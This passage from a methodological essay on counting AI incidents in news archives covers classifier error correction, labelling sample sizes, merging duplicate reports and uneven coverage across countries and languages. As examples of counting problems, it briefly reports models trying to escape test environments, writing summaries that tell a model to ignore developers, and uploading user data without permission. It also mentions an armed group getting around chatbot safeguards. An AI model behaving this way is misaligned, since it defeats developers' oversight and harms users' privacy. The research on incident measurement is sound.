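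But a filter's recall, like that of a keyword search, can change with the mix of incidents, and its false-positive rate can change with the mix of irrelevant articles. Suppose incident reports stay at 3.5% of AI news for two years, but companies start publishing detailed warnings about their products, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 1.5%. The raw count would rise by 17% relative to AI news, even though the share of incident reports had not changed. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would make the false increase larger, at 23%.

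The correction exaggerates the false trend because it divides the change by R − F. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same effect when comparing two AI models using one set of error rates for both. In a test on exam questions, the corrected comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model before using one set for both. For news, this means labelling some articles from every year, and prediction-powered inference would then make better use of those labels than this correction.

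Even then, the sample has to match the figure being corrected. A random sample from the whole year corrects the annual total even if the filter's errors changed in July, but it doesn't correct the monthly figures. A monitor such as AIM, which adds news every day, would need to keep labelling new articles.

### Errors that create or hide relationships

Many researchers want to know what incident coverage depends on, as well as how much there is. Suppose a filter often misses short articles, and local newspapers print shorter articles than national ones. A regression, which estimates how one variable changes with others, would then make local papers appear to report fewer AI incidents than national papers, even if they report just as many.

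TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found errors of this sort with real data. They compared human toxicity labels for 448,000 comments from news sites with labels from Perspective, an automatic classifier. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to call a harmless comment toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the regression used Perspective's labels, but not when it used the human labels. In a second regression, Perspective's errors obscured a relationship between likes and the disclosure of identity.

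TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that when a regression has more than one explanatory variable, even random classification errors can exaggerate a relationship, and systematic errors can bias it in any direction. In one of their simulations, the uncorrected regression gave the effect the wrong sign. Researchers often assume that classification errors only weaken relationships, so that any relationship they find must be real. That assumption holds for a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable and random errors.

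Their correction, maximum likelihood adjustment, fits two models together. One describes the relationship of interest, and the other describes how the classifier's label depends on the true label and the remaining variables. For an article without a human label, the method uses both possible true labels, each weighted by its probability. They compared it with three other corrections in four simulations, using classifiers with 72% to 74% accuracy and 100 to 400 human labels. Only maximum likelihood adjustment came close to the true effects in all four simulations.

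This method fails if its model of the errors omits something important, such as article length in the newspaper example. Design-based supervised learning doesn't need such a model when the filter's label is the outcome of the regression, because the researcher controls which articles people label by hand. Few researchers have used either method. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that classified text automatically and found that 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only one corrected for the errors.

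### How many articles to label

TeBlunthuis and colleagues say their simulations offer little guidance on the size of a validation sample. For a simple share, however, the calculation is short. To estimate a true share t to within a proportion r of its value, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about this many articles:

3.84 × (1 − t) ÷ (t × r²)

| Share of incident reports | Labels needed for ±20% | Labels needed for ±10% |
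|---|---|---|
| 9.65% (labelled RiskNet sample) | 900 | 3,600 |
| 3.5% (AI articles in Common Crawl News, as filtered) | 2,650 | 10,600 |
| 2% | 4,700 | 18,800 |
| 1 in 8,400 (all of Common Crawl News) | 807,000 | 3.2 million |

The margin of error depends on the number of incident reports in the sample. When such reports are rare, a margin of 20% requires about 96 of them and a margin of 10% about 384, regardless of how many irrelevant articles people have to read to find them.

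Stratified sampling reduces the number of articles researchers have to read. They divide the articles into groups that differ in how likely they are to be relevant, take a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the group. RiskNet's filter already sorts Common Crawl News into three groups: 80,200 incident reports, about 310,000 risk discussions and 1.91 million irrelevant articles. It makes sense to sample the risk discussions more heavily, because the filter put most of the incident reports it missed in the test into that group.

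Suppose that 79% of the articles the filter labels as incident reports really are incident reports, as are 8% of those it labels as discussions and 0.5% of those it labels as irrelevant. The corrected total is then about 98,000 incident reports. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, divides the articles to be checked among the three groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its true labels. Out of 2,000 checked articles, about 260 would come from the incident reports, 670 from the discussions and 1,070 from the irrelevant articles. A plain random sample would include only about 70 from the first group and 270 from the second.

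The margin of error falls from 21% to 11%. A plain random sample would need about 6,800 labels to match that. The weak point is the irrelevant group, where labelers would expect to find only five incident reports, each representing almost 1,800 articles. They could easily find three or eight instead, which would change the estimated total by several thousand articles.

### Could a corrected keyword count do as well?

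To estimate a single annual total, researchers need only a keyword search and a hand-labelled sample. They multiply the number of keyword matches by the share of the sample that is relevant. This estimate, listed in the table above under the hand-labelled sample, is unbiased for the reports that the search found. With 2,000 labels, its margin is about 21%, compared with 15% for PPI++ and 11% for the stratified sample, both of which need the filter. A team without a filter could label more articles to narrow the margin. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend trying manual coding first, since the labels remain useful if researchers later decide they need a classifier.

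The filter becomes more valuable as the questions become more detailed. A monthly series with a margin of 20% would take about 2,650 labels a month, or almost 32,000 a year. PPI++ would roughly halve that if the filter performed as in the example. If the filter's error rates were stable, one labelled sample could serve the whole year. A corrected keyword count also doesn't identify the individual incident reports, which researchers need if they want to read them or group them into incidents.

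Neither approach, as described so far, covers reports that the keywords missed. To find these, Rafe and Das ran their model on 499,306 police reports that the keywords had not selected, and people then read those it rated likely or borderline. Their final estimate was 5,467 crashes, only 2.5% more than the model had confirmed among the keyword matches.

A similar check on Common Crawl News is affordable. Running a language model on 500,000 rejected articles would cost about €4,000 at the price Kuzman and Ljubešić paid. If keywords find only half of all incident reports, those articles would contain about 60 or 70 of the missing reports. With RiskNet's error rates, the model would find about three quarters of them and also flag up to 4,400 irrelevant articles. Checking the flagged articles by hand would take a lot of reading, but it would give an estimate of keyword recall that doesn't depend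 on what incident collections contain.

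## Counting incidents instead of articles

Even a perfect relevance filter would give a count of articles rather than incidents. One incident can produce dozens of articles, and one article can describe several incidents, so a person or program has to decide which reports concern the same event. Mistakes in this step mostly inflate the incident count.

### Copies, follow-ups and court cases

News agencies supply the same story to many outlets. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models. The Associated Press covered the disclosure in *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Two local American broadcasters, KPBS and WCBE, republished the story through the public radio network NPR. ABC News ran it at two web addresses, first under the original headline and then as *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows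 to track it* (2026).

Simple rules remove only some of these copies. Both local stations list NPR's page as the original, so a program could merge those two by address. Matching headlines would merge three of the four. Even with both rules, the later ABC version would count as a separate story. No such rule would catch *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), which is a separately written article about the same disclosure.

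Follow-ups are harder to recognise because they contain new facts. A death, the family's lawsuit, a judge's ruling and a settlement may produce four waves of coverage over several years. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents and, like the AIID's editors, counted later investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident.

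They also compared the date a database listed for each incident with the date the harm began. Where they knew both, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was 485 days or more. Incidents can therefore be counted in the wrong year even when the total is correct.

### One article, six incidents or tens of thousands

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers all six of OpenAI's cases in one article. In one case, an unreleased model wrote summaries that included instructions to ignore developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another case consisted of two uploads to public file-hosting services, one in October and one in January.

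The article could count as one disclosure or six incidents. Counting the uploads separately makes seven, and counting every affected summary makes 33. Six seems the most sensible, because OpenAI described six distinct patterns of behaviour. But not all of them would be AI incidents under the OECD's definition. A model that invents figures during training may harm nobody, whereas one that uploads data to a public site without asking the user could violate somebody's privacy.

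Dates are uncertain too. OpenAI writes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October, eleven months before the disclosure. Perhaps OpenAI noticed it only later.

Ten days after that article, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps. According to her sources, the episodes included failed attempts, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

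A total like this depends heavily on how many tests a company runs. Mills cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not otherwise solve. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. If a database counted every attempt as an incident, this one article could add more entries than AIM had accumulated by December 2026.

It would be better not to add any of them until somebody describes a specific case. The same article mentions specific cases that can be counted, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and the breach of an Australian government website. The OECD's definition is little help here because it allows a "series of events" to be a single incident but has no rule for where a series ends.

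The AIID calls an event a "variant" if its causes, harms and system characteristics are similar to those of an incident already in the database (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). Thousands of similar escape attempts could therefore be variants of one incident, provided that the first one qualified as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous, so better editing alone won't settle these cases.

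In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four further cases. OpenAI called two of them critical but did not discover or disclose those two until months later. The four cases may have been among the episodes that Mills described, so anyone who had already added "tens of thousands" to a count could not tell whether to add four more.

### How RiskNet groups reports

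Zhang and colleagues group only the articles that their filter classified as incident reports. These 264,776 reports form about 35 billion pairs, which is too many to compare, so the method first narrows down the pairs.

1. **Retrieve candidates.** A program converts each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds the 150 reports closest to it in full text. It then does the same with a short summary of the extracted details, such as the actor, the AI system, the cause and the result. The two lists together give each report between 150 and 300 candidates.
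2. **Predict whether two reports match.** A model compares 17 extracted details, such as the type of harm and the description of what happened, and estimates the probability that both reports concern the same incident. Zhang and colleagues trained it on more than 2,000 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, with three non-matching pairs for every matching one. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones that the retrieval step had ranked highly.
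3. **Merge.** A report joins a group only if the model has matched it with every report already there. This is called complete linkage.

The summary may omit details found in the full text, but it also removes background that could make unrelated articles look similar. The 17 details don't include the date or place, although either could appear in the description of events. Leaving them out should help the model connect a lawsuit with a death a year earlier, but it could also lead the model to confuse two similar car crashes in different towns.

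The method assigns each report to exactly one incident, so Fried and Sabin's article could count towards only one of the six cases it describes, however well the model performed.

### Why looser merging produced one enormous group

Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that grouped reports whenever a chain of matches connected them. If A matches B and B matches C, then A and C join the same group, even if the model classifies them as unrelated. In preliminary experiments, this rule produced a group of more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection.

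The pairwise model's accuracy makes this less surprising. It was right on 96.3% of 244,489 test pairs, but most pairs did not match and were easy to get right. Only 50.6% of the 14,959 pairs it labelled as matches were real matches. These figures imply that it wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that concerned different incidents. At that rate, a report with 200 unrelated candidates would have about six false matches.

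In a network with random links, an average of three links per report is enough to connect about 94% of the reports into a single group. The model's errors aren't random, since it is more likely to confuse a crash with another crash than with a voice-cloning scam, but a few links between topics are enough to join large groups. Correct matches can also join groups, because an article about six incidents may match reports on each of them.

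Complete linkage prevents most such chains. A report may falsely match one article about another crash, but it is much less likely to match all five articles in that group.

Because a new report must match every existing report on an incident, one missed match can keep a genuine report out. The model found 82.2% of true matches in the test. If its errors were independent, a genuine report would match all the reports on an incident that already had four only 46% of the time (0.822⁴). The errors are probably not independent, so the real figure should be higher, but incidents with more reports are still more likely to be split.

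### Splitting is a second overcount

The method sorted the 264,776 reports into 54,386 groups, an average of 4.87 reports each. Of these groups, 29.8% contain only one report, 66.7% contain between 2 and 20, and 3.5% contain more than 20, up to a maximum of 151.

That maximum may come from the search limit, because it equals one report plus the 150 candidates that one search can return. The match could be a coincidence, since the two searches together can return up to 300 different candidates, but their results probably overlap heavily for a famous incident. If the limit did cap the group size, the most widely covered incidents are split across several groups.

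RiskNet's average number of articles per incident is close to the AIID's 4.93 reports per incident, based on figures from Richards and colleagues. This is weak evidence that RiskNet groups articles correctly, because AIID contributors submit only some of the coverage, so an automatic archive should hold more articles per incident.

A test against known incidents is more informative. Zhang and colleagues' method sorted reports on 351 incidents into 476 groups, 36% too many. They also paired each incident with at most one group and scored the overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.895, so the main group usually captured most of an incident, and most of the extra groups were fragments of incidents.

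If the same ratio held for the full collection, the 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents. This estimate is rough because the test used incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, which may be easier to tell apart than those in raw news. Some of RiskNet's groups also wrongly combine separate incidents, which makes the count too low.

The relevance filter adds another error. At its measured precision of 90.2%, about 26,000 of the grouped reports would not be incident reports. Only 16,197 groups contain a single report, so some of these false reports must have been grouped with real ones or with each other. Each group that contains only false reports inflates the incident count by one.

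Missed reports matter less for well-covered incidents. The filter may miss an incident that only one newspaper covered, but it is unlikely to miss every report of an incident that ten newspapers covered.

### AIM's four-day window

AIM receives articles that Event Registry has already grouped into events. According to the OECD, AIM compares the summary of each new incident or hazard with its existing summaries and retrieves the ten closest. It then uses OpenAI's o3-mini model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

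AIM adds articles to an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it. This captures the peak of coverage, but the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The comparison of summaries could still merge the two events, since it isn't limited to recent entries. But a summary of a court ruling may not resemble a summary of the death that led to it, and the OECD publishes no error rate for this step.

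Other projects allow more time:

| Project | What it compares | Time limit | Rule for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full text and extracted details | None | Every pair must match |
| OECD | Event summaries | Four days for adding articles | A language model accepts one of ten candidates |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Titles and summaries | 45 days for the initial groups | A language model decides, with a further check across groups |
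| *Scheming in the wild* | Social media posts about the same product and action | 60 days | Texts must be similar enough |

Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to keep records separate when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is reasonable for a database, where an editor can merge duplicates later, but it raises the count. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which grouped 895 reports of AI misbehaviour, acknowledges errors in both directions. Its researchers individually reviewed 14 viral incidents, where duplicates would have distorted the count most.

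In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for American chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. For 2024, eight entries fell to one. Duplicate entries for the same incident explain only part of the reduction, because many entries were articles about how chatbots tend to respond rather than about particular incidents.

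The AIID has the opposite problem, since a single entry can stand for one death or for thousands of conversations. Its 12 matches for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories. Mengesha and colleagues' program estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories.

### Which unit to count

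Incident counts measure how often the news reports harm from AI, and article counts measure how much coverage that harm receives. Article counts should include wire copies, because a story in 200 newspapers takes up more of the news than a story in one.

Counting articles to measure how often harm occurs adds a lot of noise. In RiskNet, the number of reports per incident has a standard deviation of 8.99, almost twice the average. If exactly 100 incidents occurred every month, with coverage varying as it does in RiskNet, the monthly number of articles would typically differ from its average by about 18%.

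Incident counts also depend partly on coverage. The more articles an incident receives, the more likely a program is to split it into several entries. If newspapers begin to follow lawsuits over AI more closely, AIM may record more incidents even if no more people are harmed. A researcher can check for this by sampling entries from each year and merging the duplicates by hand.

Even a perfect count of incidents doesn't measure how dangerous AI is per use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the harmful chatbot conversations they studied rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Meanwhile, all conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%.

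## Which countries and languages the news archives and incident collections cover

No filter or correction can recover an incident that journalists didn't report or whose coverage never reached the archive. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor, AIM, and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database (AIID) between February 2020 and July 2026. Shares this low could mean that few AI incidents happen in Africa, that few of them make the news, or that the archives don't hold the reports.

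### How small losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database:

1. **Detection.** The harm occurs and somebody could notice it.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. **Recording.** Somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches someone who reports it.
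5. **Capture.** The database picks up the report.
6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The first four determine whether there is a report at all, and the last two whether the report enters the database. Biases at the different filters multiply. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents occur in each of two countries, with these invented pass rates:

| Filter | Pass rate in country A | Incidents left | Pass rate in country B | Incidents left |
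|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 600 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 60% | 360 | 40% | 200 |
| Recording | 80% | 288 | 60% | 120 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 144 | 30% | 36 |
| Capture | 80% | 115 | 40% | 14 |
| Scope | 90% | 104 | 90% | 13 |

The database has eight times as many incidents from country A as from country B, although country B's pass rate is at least half of country A's at every filter. If the database added enough local newspapers to raise capture in country B to 80%, the count there would double to 26. That is still only a quarter of country A's count, because the rest of the gap arises before any report exists. A chart would also show incidents in country B doubling, although only the list of newspapers had changed.

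Real pass rates would be very hard to measure, since the first filters remove incidents before anyone can count them. Mengesha and colleagues describe which incidents are likely to get through. A chatbot in the United States that produces shocking output has a good chance, particularly if the output goes viral and the company issues a public statement. Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court have a moderate chance. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes has very little chance if it is used in a country where few people speak English. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone names the problem.

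### What the archives hold

*Infini-News*, the searchable version of the Common Crawl news archive, gives the most detailed account of what a large news archive contains. It has 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, and about 37% of them are in English. Two programs, GlotLID and CommonLingua, identified the language of each article:

| Language | Articles according to GlotLID | Articles according to CommonLingua |
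|---|---|---|
| English | 506.8 million | 521.3 million |
| Hindi | 20.1 million | 21.5 million |
| Greek | 18.5 million | 18.3 million |
| Romanian | 17.0 million | 16.8 million |
| Mandarin Chinese | 15.6 million | 15.8 million |
| Somali | 273,506 | 265,535 |
| Yoruba | 41,548 | 26,036 |
| Javanese | 8,035 | 49,112 |

The archive has more articles in Romanian than in Mandarin, and about 12,000 English articles for every one in Yoruba. For Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers, the two programs' article counts differ sixfold, so it isn't clear how much Javanese coverage the archive has.

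These numbers depend heavily on how the archive finds articles. Its crawler follows news feeds and sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists of a site's new pages, so outlets that maintain them are overrepresented. The archive may completely miss a small newspaper with a basic website, even if the paper publishes every day.

The number of articles in the archive also varies by month. It averages 11.6 million, peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022, and fell in 2023. *Infini-News* suggests that the fall may be connected to news publishers blocking Common Crawl's crawler, as part of a wider reaction against AI companies collecting their articles. RiskNet's counts may therefore understate growth from 2022 to 2025, because its English articles for those years come from this archive. If large Western publishers did most of the blocking, other countries' share of the archive would also have risen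 even if their reporting did not change.

American outlets supply 22% of the articles, followed by German outlets with 5.5% and Italian ones with 4.5%. No African country is among the top 15. About 17% of articles have no identified country, mostly because they come from sites with general addresses such as ".com" and little public information about who runs them.

Commercial archives cover fewer languages than the Common Crawl archive. *Infini-News* lists 31 for Factiva and 37 for LexisNexis, two services that researchers often use, whereas Common Crawl has at least 10,000 articles in each of 166 languages.

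It is less clear what AIM covers. The OECD describes its sources as "reputable international news outlets", which would seem to leave out many small local ones. The OECD also gives two conflicting figures for how many articles Event Registry, AIM's supplier, processes a day. One is less than half the roughly 380,000 articles that the Common Crawl archive gains daily, and the other is more than twice that number. It is also uncertain which languages AIM's models process. Researchers could test this directly by collecting incidents that only the Swahili or Bengali press covered, for example, and looking for them in AIM. This would be more informative than a list of supported languages, because Event Registry could support a language but collect only two newspapers in it.

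GDELT monitors news in over 100 languages, but *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) describes its index as mainly English, with local reporting in Bambara, Hausa, Tigrinya and Burmese largely absent. Media Cloud has collected articles from 1.1 million outlets since 2008, but the list of English-language outlets that researchers use to filter GDELT's results averages only six sites per country.

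Archives of web articles also miss incidents reported only on local radio, which matters most where radio is people's main source of news. They omit outlets that publish on Facebook or WhatsApp instead of their own websites. Where an outlet's website is unstable, a researcher may find a link to an article but not the article itself.

### From 21,383 outlets to 168

Researchers often narrow the range of outlets further while cleaning their data. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* reports how many outlets remained at each step:

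| Step | Links or articles | Outlets | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT search for English AI keywords | 1,218,058 | 21,383 | 30 |
| Keep outlets on Media Cloud's list | 235,636 | 600 | 30 |
| Keep outlets with a suitable political rating | 163,314 | 277 | – |
| Download the text | 42,853 | 168 | 27 |

In the final sample, 43% of the articles come from the United States, 12% from India and 11% from the United Kingdom. Another 4% come from Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Uganda combined, and none come from Latin America. Malta has 359 articles, more than Germany (253) or France (217), because the search covered only English, an official language in Malta.

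The last step lost almost three quarters of the remaining articles to paywalls, registration walls and missing pages. Paywalls may remove more American and British articles than Nigerian ones, while dead links may do the opposite, so these losses don't necessarily favour rich countries.

Allaham and colleagues used a similar procedure for six countries and ended up with 12,385 articles that described a negative impact of AI. The number of outlets varied widely:

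| Country | Outlets | Articles | Largest outlet's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69 | 7,983 | 10% (Forbes) |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 2,114 | 38% (The Guardian) |
| India | 4 | 1,255 | 47% (The Times of India) |
| Australia | 7 | 561 | 40% (The Sydney Morning Herald) |
| Israel | 4 | 266 | 71% (The Jerusalem Post) |
| South Africa | 3 | 206 | 72% (Daily Maverick) |

They find that South African news puts the most emphasis on socioeconomic and environmental risks, which appear in 45% of its articles compared with 37% in the United States. They suggest that this may reflect the importance of social justice in African countries. But 148 of the 206 South African articles come from Daily Maverick, so the result may reflect the interests of one newsroom. Their statistical test compares article counts and can't separate the effect of a country from that of its dominant outlet.

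### Who and what the incident collections cover

The incident collections also concentrate on a few countries. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AIAAIC repository as it stood on 5 May 2024. Three countries accounted for 59% of its 905 incidents: the United States (46.9%), the United Kingdom (6.5%) and China (5.9%). AIAAIC's country field covers where an incident originated, where it mainly had its effects, or both, so the American share probably includes some harm that American products caused in other countries.

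Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 AIID incidents they examined. The eight most common sources of reports, led by The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times, were all American or British. The group of contributors has probably grown since then, as Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors in 2026. Most of them submit incidents they come across while reading the news, so the database partly reflects what they read. Some also run keyword searches or use translation software to find incidents in other languages.

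According to Iradukunda, the AIID scans regional sources, including African newspapers and fact-checking services. This may explain why Africa's share of incidents is three times as high in the AIID as in AIM. AIM probably still has more African incidents. If the shares held when Mengesha and colleagues counted the collections, AIM had about 120 (1.3% of 9,218) and the AIID had about 60 (4.2% of 1,460).

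Most of the African incidents are deepfakes, scams and other information-related harms. Iradukunda attributes this to such harms being easier to discover than harms that are diffuse or happen inside institutions. The AIID's use of fact-checkers may add to the imbalance, since a fact-checker is much more likely to expose a fake video of a president than a faulty credit score. These records are therefore not enough to conclude that deepfakes are the main way AI harms Africans.

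### Why population is a poor benchmark

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, or about 18% of the world's population, but its share of AIM's incidents is only about a fourteenth of its share of population. There is no reason to expect the two shares to match, because people differ greatly in how much contact they have with AI.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing harm with exposure, which they define as the opportunity for harm to occur. According to the figures they cite, the United States has about 4% of the world's people but roughly 18% of ChatGPT's users. Its share of AIAAIC incidents is about 11 times its share of the population, but only 2.6 times its share of ChatGPT users. ChatGPT use is a crude measure of exposure because AIAAIC also covers cars, facial recognition and other systems unrelated to chatbots.

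The best benchmark depends on the harm. For crashes it might be the miles that automated cars drive, and for cloned-voice fraud it might be the number of people who receive scam calls, which surveys can estimate. Use of AI within a country isn't enough, because people can be harmed by a system used abroad. Iradukunda gives the example of attackers outside Africa who use AI to break into African computer networks.

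Comparing a country or region's share of an archive's AI articles with its share of the incidents in a collection drawn from that archive also helps test the capture and scope filters. If African outlets publish 4% of the articles and African incidents make up 4% of the collection, the collection isn't losing African incidents disproportionately. The comparison can't measure how many incidents journalists never reported.

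### What disasters and terrorist attacks show about coverage

Researchers can measure missing coverage much better when they have a separate list of events. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for articles about each of 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. The disasters came from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and the US Geological Survey's earthquake records, and the attacks came from the Global Terrorism Database. Cai and colleagues included only attacks that had more than ten casualties or were among the three worst in their country.

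They searched about 42 million Media Cloud articles, of which 31 million were in English, 8.2 million in Spanish and 3.2 million in French. Their method, FAME (Fingerprint to Article Matching for Events), describes each event by its type, country and starting date, such as a storm in India on 20 May 2020. It then works in two steps:

1. **Find candidates.** A program selects articles from within seven days of the starting date that contain a word for the type of event and a word for the place. For a storm in India, "cyclone" and "Kolkata" would be enough.
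2. **Check the match.** GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the headline and first three sentences and answers whether the text discusses a recent event of that type in that country.

The results differed greatly by language:

| Language | Candidate articles | Matched articles | Median per event | Most for one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82,268 | 18,658 | 13 | 2,405 |
| Spanish | 61,460 | 7,506 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
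| French | 8,571 | 1,277 | 0 | 167 |

For at least half of the events, the method found no French article. Average precision and recall were above 93% in all three languages, but this doesn't prove that events with no matched articles had no coverage. For most types of event, Cai and colleagues checked only examples with at least five matched articles. They also measured recall only among the candidate articles, so an article that used an unexpected place name wouldn't count as a miss.

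They then used regressions to see how coverage varied with 47 characteristics of the events and countries. The number of deaths was a strong predictor in every language, but far from the only one. For example, the eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person and received 2,617 articles, almost as many as Cyclone Amphan in India, which killed 90.

American news gave more coverage to disasters and terrorist attacks in countries with a higher gross domestic product (GDP). According to the regression, a disaster in Nigeria would need ten times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same attention, and a terrorist attack would need 21 times as many. News in all three languages gave more coverage to attacks in countries that traded heavily with the outlet's home country, but trade had no clear effect on coverage of disasters.

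In an earlier study, Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to receive equal coverage on American television. Cai and colleagues found no significant reduction in coverage for Africa once they accounted for GDP and other factors, which suggests that wealth matters more than location. But the two studies aren't directly comparable. The earlier one covered 1968 to 2002, including much of the Cold War, when Americans had a particular interest in Eastern Europe. The newer one covers only six months, during which the COVID-19 pandemic dominated the news.

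Nemkova found an even larger gap in coverage of armed conflict. For each of 22 countries, she divided the number of GDELT articles about conflict by the number of events in ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. Between January 2020 and February 2026, Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. Unlike Cai and colleagues, she didn't match articles to particular events, so the ratio can be misleading. Poland's, for example, is high because of coverage connected with the war in neighbouring Ukraine rather than violence in Poland.

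These studies make it likely that AI incidents in poorer countries also receive less coverage, but researchers can't derive a correction factor from them. A rich country probably has both more AI use and more coverage of each incident. For disasters, researchers can use the list of events to separate the number of events from the coverage per event, but a count of AI incidents in the news combines the two.

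### Why AI incidents have no separate record

Seismometers record an earthquake whether or not a newspaper mentions it. The use of AI often leaves no comparable record, and the victim of a phone scam may never learn that the voice was artificial. Lists of attacks and conflicts aren't fully independent of the news. The Global Terrorism Database relies on media sources, and ACLED uses news alongside reports from governments and aid organisations. Nemkova points out that ACLED therefore misses more events where journalists have less access, so the true gap in coverage would be wider than her figures show.

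Official reporting could eventually provide a better record. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain AI systems, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities that receive the reports have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most severe events. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

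Car crashes are a partial exception because the US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. A researcher could match those reports to news articles by date and place, much as Cai and colleagues did with disasters, and estimate what share of the crashes AIM contains. The estimate would apply only to one kind of harm in one country, but it would measure the effect of several filters that can now only be guessed.

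Another option is capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose AIM has 120 African incidents, the AIID has 60, and 40 appear in both. The AIID then contains a third of AIM's incidents. If it also contains a third of all reported African incidents, the total is 60 ÷ (1/3), or 180. The two lists together have 140, so both missed 40.

This calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIM and the AIID share many sources, so both probably contain the same well-covered incidents and miss the same obscure ones. The true total would then be higher than 180. A list from local courts, consumer groups or hospitals would be a much better second source than another news database.

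### Proposals for monitoring in Africa

Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program who studies AI governance in the Global South, argues that the main problem is weak monitoring in Africa rather than a failure by the databases. She wants local researchers, journalists and civil society groups to document incidents and submit them to the AIID. She also calls on African governments to set up national monitoring and on foreign funders to support it. Countries could share what they learn through an existing international network on AI measurement and evaluation, or through agreements with national AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office.

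Her strongest example of what local investigation can find is a July 2026 report on Boko Haram, an armed group active around Lake Chad. It describes how members used widely available chatbots to plan attacks and design weapons, and how they got around the models' safeguards. The information is useful well beyond the region because other groups could use the same methods. Ordinary news coverage would be unlikely to uncover much of this, since it happens in private conversations with chatbots.

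Unlike adding newspapers to an archive, local monitoring could help with detection, attribution and recording as well as capture. But it would make the counts harder to compare over time. At Iradukunda's average share, about 15 of the AIID's 362 incidents in 2025 would be African. One contributor in Nairobi who added one more incident a week would raise the African share from about 4% to 16% within a year. Anyone comparing regions or years would need to know when such monitoring began and how many people were doing it.

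## How well search terms and classifiers work outside English

An archived incident report in Swahili or Bengali still has to pass a keyword search and a filter. If these miss more reports in one language than in another, or accept more irrelevant articles, the counts for the two languages will differ even when journalists have covered the same number of incidents in each.

### Translating a keyword list

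In English, one phrase is enough to search for "artificial intelligence". In Croatian, adjectives and nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so the same phrase may appear as *umjetna inteligencija*, *umjetne inteligencije* or *umjetnu inteligenciju*. An exact-phrase search for the dictionary form misses the others. The query `umjetn* inteligencij*` finds them all if the archive accepts wildcards.

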